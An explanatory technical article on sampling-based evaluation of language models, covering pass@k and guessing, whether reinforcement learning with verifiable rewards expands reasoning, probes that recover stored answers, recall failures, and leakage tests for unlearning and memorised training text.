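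Greedy decoding can do worse than sampling for models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill, because they get stuck in loops. These models are usually sampled at a moderate temperature instead. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) use DeepSeek's settings, T = 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They found that a model trained with reinforcement learning performed about equally well across temperatures, while the model it started from got worse above T = 1. None of these experiments includes a leading model from late 2026, so they do not show how large the gap is for those models.

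### When guessing is enough

On a question with four options, a model that picks at random is right 25% of the time. With ten samples, its chance of being right at least once is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. This is close to the 97% for Canberra in the Australian example, where the model has some information about the answer. Picking at random among the three cities would do better, at 98%, because the model gives Canberra a probability slightly below one third.

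Llama-3 scores 90.3% on MMLU-Redux when one correct answer among 32 samples is enough, but random guessing on four-option questions would score 99.99%. Llama-3 does worse because it repeats the same wrong answers to some questions, even though its average score of 50.7% is twice what guessing would get. At large k, pass@k on multiple-choice questions mostly measures how varied the answers are.

Questions without listed options can have the same problem. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Their starting model solved every problem at least once within 8,192 samples, but random guessing among those 30 values would solve 97% of them with just 100 samples. Answers to the AIME, an American mathematics contest that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of its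 problems with 256 samples and 64% with 1,024.

A long proof or a working program is hard to produce by guessing. Yue and colleagues point out that passing all of a program's tests by guesswork is nearly impossible. A single success in 1,000 attempts is therefore good evidence that the model can produce a real solution, provided the tests are thorough enough to reject wrong programs. It doesn't show that the model would succeed on the next attempt, or that it could identify the correct program among the 999 failures. This matters less for proofs that a computer can check, because the user can run the checker on every attempt and keep the one that passes. Pass@k is then close to the success rate the user gets, though it leaves out the computing time spent on failed attempts.

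A high pass@k can also matter when the answer should never appear. Researchers testing whether a model has really lost certain knowledge use a related measure called leak@k.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The choice of k can determine how researchers judge a training method. Many reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model samples several answers to a problem, a program marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this lets models solve new problems or only makes them more likely to find solutions they could already produce.

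*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes training that expands a model's capability from training that improves its efficiency. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it can solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Training expands capability if the new model can solve at least one problem outside the old model's boundary. It improves efficiency if the new model is more likely than the old one to solve a problem on a single attempt, when both can solve it given unlimited attempts.

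Taken literally, this definition implies that no training could expand a model's boundary under plain sampling, because plain sampling would eventually produce any solution that fits within the length limit. With top-p 0.95, some solutions are out of reach, but the decoding settings determine which ones. In practice, researchers use a large finite k, often between 128 and 1,024.

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case that RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a common RLVR algorithm called GRPO and tested it on 821 competition-style problems that they had kept out of training:

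| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score when it was judged by one attempt, but lowered its score when it was judged by 256. In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

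Yue and colleagues also checked whether decoding could explain the loss. They raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, which helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k. By contrast, the distilled model they tested, which was trained on solutions written by a stronger model, beat its base model at every k.

Some of the base model's right answers could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its right answers to problems it solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, 5 of 6 did, excluding one unclear case.

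In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that guessing still distorts the comparison. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its final answer are right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. When only final answers counted, the base model caught up as K, the number of attempts, grew. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. A judge model checked the reasoning in each solution several times, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it makes mistakes.

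Trained models also score better when the measure requires reliability. On five types of maths problem that differed from the training problems, Dragoi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only 1.1% of problems with a success rate of at least 80%. GRPO training raised this to 12.0%. That is a large practical gain, but it does not show whether the model can now solve problems that it previously could not solve at all.

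*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tests that question more directly. It retests problems that the base model failed to solve in 256 attempts at later points in training, and some become solvable. However, some could have been solved on a second round without any training, since a problem that the base model solves 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. The paper also found that training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training on easier ones could lower it. Overall pass@256 could therefore fall even if the model improves on hard problems.

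*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why such gains are hard to get with standard RLVR. If none of the sampled answers to a problem is right, training has no successful solution to reinforce. When a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, a set of eight samples includes a right answer less than 1% of the time. The paper argues that training needs some outside structure, such as a curriculum, to overcome this.

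Other papers support the more pessimistic view. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current RLVR mostly preserves the range of problems a model can solve, and *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses fall on problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where repeated attempts help most.

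Both sides had mostly assumed that base models overtake trained ones at large k. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested this statistically, requiring clear evidence that the trained model led at small k and trailed at larger k. Of nine public RLVR models tested with typical limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models.

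The length limit turned out to matter a great deal. Base models often write longer answers, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. For one model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, the crossover was absent with a limit of 8,000 tokens, visible but statistically unsupported at 16,000, and supported at 32,000. On 1,060 new competition problems with the highest limit, the differences between trained and base models were:

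| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Supported crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

ProRL's developers trained it for an unusually long time and argued that this expands what a model can solve. In Yang's test, it gained the most at k = 1 but still fell behind at k = 128.

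Yang also found that RLVR affects hard problems unevenly. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Averaged over the two problems, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is 41% for the trained model and 11% for the base model. The base model is slightly ahead with six attempts and leads by 69% to 50% with ten. Across the models Yang studied, the trained models did worse at large k because of the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could solve but on which the trained model kept repeating a wrong answer. Other problems of similar difficulty became several times easier.

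The evidence partly supports both sides. RLVR clearly makes many solutions more likely, but it can also make some previously solvable problems practically unsolvable, and some training methods may make new problems solvable. Comparing models at only one value of k cannot separate these effects.

Companies and researchers still have to make decisions from such comparisons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a team that tested its models on 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each. The base model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19, including none of the ten that the base model had missed, so the team cancelled a longer training run. The guide acknowledges that the sample was small and that a different training method might have done better. Even if training had given each of those ten problems a 10% chance of becoming solvable, there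 would have been a 35% chance that none of them did.

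## Known answers that repeated sampling does not produce

Repeated sampling can miss an answer that a model appears to have stored. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per question. On some questions the right answer never appeared, even though a probe on the model's hidden states ranked it above every wrong one. Plain sampling gives every answer some probability, so a stored answer should turn up eventually, but that can take more than 1,000 samples.

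### A thousand samples per question

The experiment used three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. About 1,700 questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these four relations because the answers are unambiguous and hard to guess. For each question they took one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at T = 1, and a judge model compared each one with the true answer.

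On 56% of the questions, every sample was wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the true answer to the list and had the probe score it alongside the model's answers. On 9% of all questions, the true answer got the top score even though the model had not produced it in any sample. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only those questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

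An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples may still be possible. If its probability is 0.1% per sample, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 samples will not include it. If its probability is one in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 69,000 samples for an even chance of seeing it at least once.

They also measured how accurate each model would be with different ways of picking one answer from the 1,000 samples:

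| How the answer is picked | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, for comparison | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| One sample at random | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Most common sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Sample with the highest output probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
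| The same, with the true answer added to the list | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Oracle: a right sample, if there is one | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

Using a trained probe to choose among a thousand sampled answers raised accuracy by only 2.5 points over a single greedy answer. Adding the correct answer to the samples raised it another 8.3 points, so some of the errors occurred because the models never generated the correct answer.

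The oracle row is the same as pass@1,000. On about 21% of questions, the samples included a right answer, but the probe scored a wrong one higher. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these right answers were guesses. An evaluator who used pass@1,000 to test knowledge would conclude that the models know these facts but not the 9% that only the probe picked out.

The question about who makes the Volvo B58 bus shows how this can happen. Gemma gave "Volvo" a probability of 0.012, so about 12 of the 1,000 samples should be "Volvo". The judge accepts that answer, so the question is not one of the 9%. Gekhman and colleagues point out that Gemma may have produced "Volvo" only because the word is in the question. The more specific answer in the dataset, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the samples, although the probe scored it highest.

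That top score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465. The score is the estimated chance that an answer is right, so the probe rated "Volvo Buses" slightly more likely wrong than right. "Volvo" got 0.080 and "BMW Group" 0.065. The order of the candidates is perfect, but the evidence behind it is weaker than the phrase "perfect knowledge" suggests.

### What a probe can show

The information probably comes from the model, because the linear probe was trained only on other facts and could not have learned who made the B58. The probe also ranked answers better than any score based on output probabilities, across all three models and four relations. Its average advantage in K, the share of answer pairs in the right order, was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

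Luck could still explain some cases. The Volvo question had only four wrong candidates, and a random ranking would put a given right answer above all four a fifth of the time. The average gap across hundreds of questions is much stronger evidence than the result on any single question.

A more general objection is that the information may be visible without a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

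Most of that information was also in the model's output. The YES token always scored higher than the NO token, so changing the temperature would not have made NO the more likely answer. But the lead was larger for valid conclusions, and its size alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.89. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to about 0.01.

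A badly placed cut-off can't explain the result in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the candidates. Another finding by Villuri and colleagues casts more doubt on the result. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as a probe on hidden states, or better. The probe in *Inside-Out* was trained on correct answers from greedy decoding and wrong answers sampled at a high temperature, which can produce garbled text. It could have learned partly to score tidy names higher, which would favor true answers taken from a database because they are usually tidy names.

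Probes can also detect how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states mostly did as well as probes on the model's own, largely because models tend to get the same questions right. On factual questions where two models differed, probes on the model's own states did about 5% better, but in mathematics they did no better. *Inside-Out* avoids this particular problem by comparing answers to the same question.

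*LUMOS* (2026) measures how much knowledge a model retains by the average score a probe gives to right answers, without comparing it to the average for wrong answers. A probe that scored wrong answers just as highly would get the same result, so this average alone doesn't show whether the probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

For the 9%, the safest claim is that someone with the right classifier can recover the answer from the model once that answer is on a list. This is useful to know, especially for anyone worried about what a model might reveal later. But it does not show that the model uses the information when it answers, and I would not call the information knowledge without naming the test it passed.

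### Stored facts that models recall only in some contexts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found a similar gap without using hidden states. It tested 13 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight samples per task at T = 1. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. In the encoding test, the model is given the Wikipedia passage up to Paterson's name. In the knowing test, it is given a question about the band without the passage.

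The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25% to 33%. Even with reasoning, they failed on 11% to 12%.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each task and question would encode 99% of facts but know only 66%. Real results are not independent, though, and the gap remains under an easier rule. On questions that follow the order of the original text, GPT-5 still failed to recall 17% of the facts it had encoded.

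The failures also follow a pattern that noise would not produce. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but popularity made a larger difference to recall. Of the encoded facts, the model recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Most models also did worse on reversed questions, such as those that give the bassist and ask for the band when the text mentions the band first. This disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice options, so the models could recognise answers that they did not produce.

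Larger models store more facts, but they don't necessarily recall a larger share of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share it had encoded but could not recall rose, peaking at 40% when the model answered without reasoning.

### Reasoning as a way to recall

In models built for reasoning, turning reasoning on recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. If reasoning mainly worked by deduction or lucky variation, the difference should be smaller. With reasoning on, the eight answers also became more consistent with each other, which is the opposite of what extra variety would produce.

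*Thinking to Recall* comes closest to repeating the 1,000-sample experiment on newer models. It drew up to 100 samples per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, partly on the same kinds of question as *Inside-Out*. Pass@k was higher with reasoning for every model and dataset, and the gap often grew with k. On one benchmark, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B at some sample counts. Drawing more samples without reasoning did not close the gap. These models have also been superseded. The study did not use a probe, so it does not show how many of the missing answers the models had stored.

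Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, raised accuracy on short factual questions from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Writing the phrase only once helped less. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition lowered accuracy, and no amount of it matched real reasoning.

The rest of the gain from reasoning comes mostly from recalling related facts. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but when allowed to reason, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The experimenters then removed the answer from the list, put the remaining facts in the prompt and turned reasoning off. The model still answered correctly. Across the benchmarks, short lists like this recovered most of the gain from reasoning.

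By default, reasoning models may not make full use of reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that these models recall more facts when the prompt tells them to think step by step, though they do not need this instruction for mathematics or coding. So even with reasoning on, whether a model recalls a fact can depend on the prompt.

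### The wrong first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the point in the answer where recall fails. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three sets of English trivia and search questions. When a model's greedy answer was wrong, they supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue greedily. They left out one-token answers, since the first token would have been the whole answer.

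This one token corrected between 22% and 49% of the errors, depending on the model. It corrected more than 40% for all but the three weakest models, and the rate hardly changed with size (46.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 46.7% for Llama-3.1-70B). The cue also made some correct answers wrong, including 5.5% of the 8B model's correct answers.

This happens because a decoder cannot take back a token. If the model starts with the wrong one, every later token has to fit that start, and the result is a fluent wrong answer. Uncertainty was highest at the first token and fell sharply afterwards. The benefit depended on the first token being right. A random one lowered accuracy by 23 points on average, and a plausible but wrong one lowered it by 7 to 15 points in tests on the two larger Llama models.

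However, supplying the right first token also gives the model information about the answer. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without having stored the fact. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities, and tested each question with both its own first token and its partner's. The Paris question might be tried with "P" and then with the "L" of London. They matched the pairs so that the model had assigned the two tokens about the same probability, and used only questions where the right token was not among the model's likely candidates.

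Both tokens narrow the answer down in the same way, so a model that used them only for that purpose should be equally confident after either one. The four models in this test were more confident after the right token on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. This is clear evidence of some recognition, but the models were more confident after the wrong token on at least a third of questions. The share of errors that the cue corrects is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how many are recall failures at the first token.

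Sampled reasoning gives some independent support. With 16 samples that reasoned before answering, Llama-3.1-8B solved 77% of the problems it had missed until given the cue, compared with 59% of all the problems it had missed. But the models could rarely find the right first character on their own. When Sok and colleagues had the 8B model try 36 different first characters and keep the answer it was most confident in, that answer usually began with the model's original wrong character.

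### When more samples help

For Llama-3.1-8B, the right first token was outside the top-p 0.95 set on 57% of errors, so sampling at T = 1 with that truncation could never begin an answer with it. Sok and colleagues started an answer with each token inside the set and completed it greedily. This produced a right answer for 63% of the errors where the set contained the right first token, but for only 25% of those where it didn't. In that 25%, the right answer was always worded differently.

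Without truncation, a model can always sample the right first token, but that token's probability affects how many samples an evaluator needs. Suppose a model completes the answer correctly 60% of the time once it has the right first token. If that token has a probability of 0.1, 16 samples will include the right answer 63% of the time. If the token has a probability of 0.001, 100 samples will include the right answer only 6% of the time, and 1,000 samples will include it 45% of the time.

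Sampling helps most when the right answer is likely but greedy decoding misses it. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. Three ways of starting that answer had probabilities of 0.244, 0.115 and 0.131, for a total of 0.49. A wrong start had 0.312, so greedy decoding chose it. Sampling at T = 1 is more likely to produce a right start than the wrong one, but at T = 0.5 it is slightly less likely to, because lowering the temperature reduces the share of an answer whose probability is split between several wordings.

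A model can get the first token right and still give the wrong answer. Yeom and colleagues also describe a model that should have answered "Adam Smith" but answered "Adam Levine". The probability of "Adam" includes every Adam the model might name, so a high probability for the first token can overstate how close the model is to the right answer.

If 1,000 samples contain no right answer, an evaluator can conclude that the model is very unlikely to give it with that prompt and those settings. Turning reasoning on or adding context is then a better test of whether the model lacks the fact than drawing another 1,000 samples, because either change can make the right first token more probable.

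## Whether a model has forgotten what it was made to unlearn

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Some developers need it because data protection laws, such as the EU's GDPR, let people demand that companies delete their personal data. Others want to stop a model from repeating copyrighted text or helping someone make a weapon. The training uses a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of material the model should keep.

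Researchers disagree on what counts as successful unlearning. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, distinguish two goals. Exact unlearning aims for a model equivalent to one that never trained on the forget set, while heuristic unlearning aims for a model that refuses to produce that material. A model that never saw a fact can still guess it, so exact unlearning does not guarantee that the fact will never appear in the model's output.

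The usual test is to ask the model questions about the forget set, take one greedy answer to each, and count wrong answers as forgetting. Suppose a model trained to forget Australia's capital ends up with the probabilities in the earlier example. It would pass the test because its greedy answer is Sydney, but at T = 1 it would still answer Canberra 30% of the time.

### How much a clean answer proves

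Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argued that a single deterministic answer cannot show that knowledge is gone, because people use models with sampling. They proposed drawing n answers to each question and calculating an upper bound on the chance that the next one leaks the forgotten information. If none of the n answers leaks, the bound is:

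$$1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

Here α is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. At α = 0.05, one clean sample shows only that the chance of a leak is below 95%. A hundred clean samples lower the bound to 3.0%, and 1,024 lower it to 0.3%, but it never reaches zero. A greedy answer does not support even the 95% bound, because it isn't a random draw.

When a grader gives partial credit, with scores from 0 to 1, Scholten and colleagues bound the chance that an answer scores above a chosen level x. The bound is the share of samples above x plus √(ln(1/α)/2n), which is 3.8 percentage points for 1,024 samples. It is looser because it holds for every x at once. They also derive bounds on the average leakage and its standard deviation.

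Researchers tested a Llama 2 model that another group had trained to forget Harry Potter, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. With greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked. With sampling, the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions. This bound also depends on the number of samples, and would be just above 10% even if none of 28 answers leaked. The model therefore may not have leaked more than 10% of the time on those questions.

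The average over many samples can also miss the problem. For two of the unlearning methods Scholten and colleagues tested, the average sampled score matched the greedy score, but individual answers varied considerably. They therefore suggested using the average plus twice the standard deviation as a quick score during development. They also proposed training models to give less varied answers to questions about the forget set, which makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding.

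Their bounds apply only to the exact prompts tested. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of sampling as one of three recovery checks in a benchmark for models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### Leak@k

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the most revealing of k answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1, \ldots, S_k)\right]$$

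Each S is the score of one sampled answer, from 0 (no leak) to 1 (complete leak). If the grader gives only 0 or 1, leak@k is the same as pass@k, applied to answers that should not appear.

As with pass@k, evaluators draw more than k answers and average over every possible group of k, here taking the highest score in each group. If $s_{(j)}$ is the j-th lowest of the n scores, the estimate is:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}} \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{j-1}{k-1}\, s_{(j)}$$

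The binomial coefficient inside the sum is the number of groups in which $s_{(j)}$ is the highest score. For example, if three answers score 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the highest scores in the three pairs are 0.5, 1 and 1. Leak@2 is their average, 0.83.

Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers to each prompt and calculated leak@k for values of k up to 128. They used temperatures and top-p values of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1 on three benchmarks:

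| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Model | How they scored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 20 of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each | Llama-3.2-1B | Whether the answer implies the true one, according to a small classifier |
| MUSE-News | Facts from BBC news articles | Llama-2-7B | Word overlap with a short correct answer |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology | Zephyr-7B | Multiple-choice accuracy, and a judge model for free-text answers |

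On TOFU, they also tested a model retrained without the 20 authors. The results at T = 1 and top-p 1, with the available greedy scores for comparison, were:

| Model | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on all the authors | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.786 | 0.835 |
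| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| NPO with reduced variety | 0.252 | 0.246 | 0.589 | 0.712 | 0.764 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.496 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | – | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.480 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | – | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.041 |

NPO, a widely used unlearning method, penalises a model for giving the forgotten answers more probability than it did before unlearning. A model trained with NPO leaked on 20.6% of questions when one answer was sampled per question, and on 74.5% when 128 were sampled and at least one leaked. Adding the reduced-variety training that Scholten and colleagues proposed slightly increased leakage for every number of sampled answers.

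On MUSE-News, NPO's score rose from 0.23 at k = 1 to 0.94 at k = 128, close to the original model's 0.97. On WMDP, leakage also increased with k for RMU, which disrupts the model's hidden states. Guessing can easily produce such an increase on multiple-choice questions, but the judge model's scores showed a similar rise for free-text answers.

The NPO model scored 26% on WMDP at every k and every setting, about what a model would score by always choosing the same letter. Its free-text answers were often gibberish. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model. NPO prevented leakage partly by damaging the model's ability to answer.

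### Why top-p mattered more than temperature

On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k at temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, but it grew clearly at temperature 0.2 and top-p 1. Both settings make sampling less random, but only top-p truncation can reduce a token's probability to zero.

For example, one MUSE-News question is about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which the model was meant to forget was £45.50. In samples that leaked the answer, "4" had an average probability of only 0.18 after the pound sign, but later tokens in the price had probabilities of 0.64 and 0.86, so the model was likely to finish the right price once it happened to start it.

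Suppose another token had a probability of 0.6 at the point where "4" had 0.18, and the remaining tokens were all very unlikely. Top-p 0.2 would keep only the 0.6 token, so the model would never begin the right price. At T = 0.2 without truncation, "4" would still have a probability of about 0.24%, so 128 samples would have a 27% chance of including it at least once.

The result also depends on which values the experiment compared. Top-p 0.2 is so strict that it often amounts to greedy decoding. At the more common 0.95, the "4" in this example could still be sampled. On MUSE-News, raising either temperature or top-p increased leakage, although top-p still had the larger effect.

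### The model that never saw the facts

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. That conclusion is much less secure because their retrained model, which never trained on the 20 authors, would also fail by the same standard. Its leakage rose from 0.169 at k = 1 to 0.622 at k = 128.

Much of this is probably guessing. As on benchmarks, drawing many samples gives a model more chances to guess correctly, and many TOFU questions ask about things like an author's genre, which has few plausible answers.

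Training on some of the invented authors may also help a model answer questions about the others. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, and its accuracy improved on questions about other authors too. The invented profiles evidently share patterns that a model can learn from one author and apply to another.

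Grading errors also accumulate as k grows. If the classifier wrongly marks 0.5% of clean answers as leaks, and its errors are independent, it has a 47% chance of marking at least one of 128 clean answers as a leak. The classifier can also count an incomplete answer as a full leak. One true answer describes an author's books as covering leadership, personal growth, professional development and organisational effectiveness, and the classifier counted an answer that left out organisational effectiveness as a full leak.

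The retrained model for MUSE-News also produced some of the supposedly forgotten answers. One question was which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland. The right answer, 669, appeared among the model's 64 samples, but it is not hard to guess.

NPO still seems to retain some knowledge of the authors, because it leaked more than the retrained control at every k, by 0.037 at k = 1 and 0.123 at k = 128. BLUR-NPO, a variant that handles forgetting and retaining as two linked optimisation problems, leaked less than the control at every k, so its score of 0.552 at k = 128 is not evidence that it failed to forget.

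The control also changes the conclusion drawn from greedy decoding. NPO's greedy score was 0.190, more than twice the retrained model's 0.083, so a greedy test with this control would have detected the remaining knowledge without any sampling. With one sampled answer per question, the difference would have looked much smaller (0.206 against 0.169).

### Rankings that depend on k

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the ranking of methods mostly stayed the same across settings and sample counts (k). LoUK and BLUR-NPO were an exception. LoUK leaked less than half as much as BLUR-NPO at k = 1 (0.049 against 0.109) and slightly less at k = 64, but more at k = 128 (0.602 against 0.552). A developer who expects each user to ask once would choose LoUK, but might choose BLUR-NPO if worried about users who ask many times.

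To summarise how leakage grows, the paper fits this curve to each method:

$$L_k = 1 - (1 - L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

Here $L_1$ is the leakage from one answer, and a larger γ means faster growth. The fitted curves predict 0.52 for LoUK and 0.54 for BLUR-NPO at k = 128, but the measured values are in the opposite order. The summary doesn't show the change in ranking, so reporting the full set of leak@k values is safer.

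RULE, the paper's own method, had by far the lowest leakage on TOFU. It repeatedly samples answers from the model, adds any leaking answers to the forget set, and trains again. On TOFU it used the same questions and classifier for training and testing, which probably makes the result look better than it should. On MUSE-News, where the training and test questions did not overlap, RULE-NPO scored 0.68 at k = 128, better than BLUR-NPO's 0.79. At k = 1 it did slightly worse, with 0.15 against 0.12.

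### The same problem with memorised text

Researchers who study whether models memorise their training data have faced the same choice between one greedy answer and many samples. Their standard test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next 50 exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this yes-or-no test with the number of attempts needed to extract the passage. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p_z$, the number n needed for a chance p of at least one success is:

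$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

In one example, greedy decoding matched the first 36 tokens, then failed because the correct next token was only the second most probable. Sampling at temperature 1 from the 40 most probable tokens produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so 14 attempts would have a 90% chance of producing it at least once.

Evaluators know the exact text, so they can compute $p_z$ without sampling by running the model over the text once and multiplying the token probabilities. This is harder for the facts in TOFU, because a model can state each one in many ways.

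Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 Enron emails with greedy decoding, but up to 9.04% were extractable with enough samples. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If extraction has to be 99.9% certain, the sampled rate takes more than 169 attempts per passage to reach the greedy rate. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling at every number of attempts. *PrivacyGuard*, a 2025 framework for privacy audits, has since adopted the sampling measure.

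Hayes and colleagues tested emails the model had not seen to check how often matches occur by chance. Of these, 0.3% had at least a 90% chance of being reproduced within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. This suggests that chance explains few of the matches with training emails, although the unseen emails came from a spam collection and may have been harder to predict than the Enron emails used in training.

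Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the measure to whole books. They counted a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the first Harry Potter book, but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. In a book published after the model's training, nothing came close to the threshold except the copyright notice and popular quotations.

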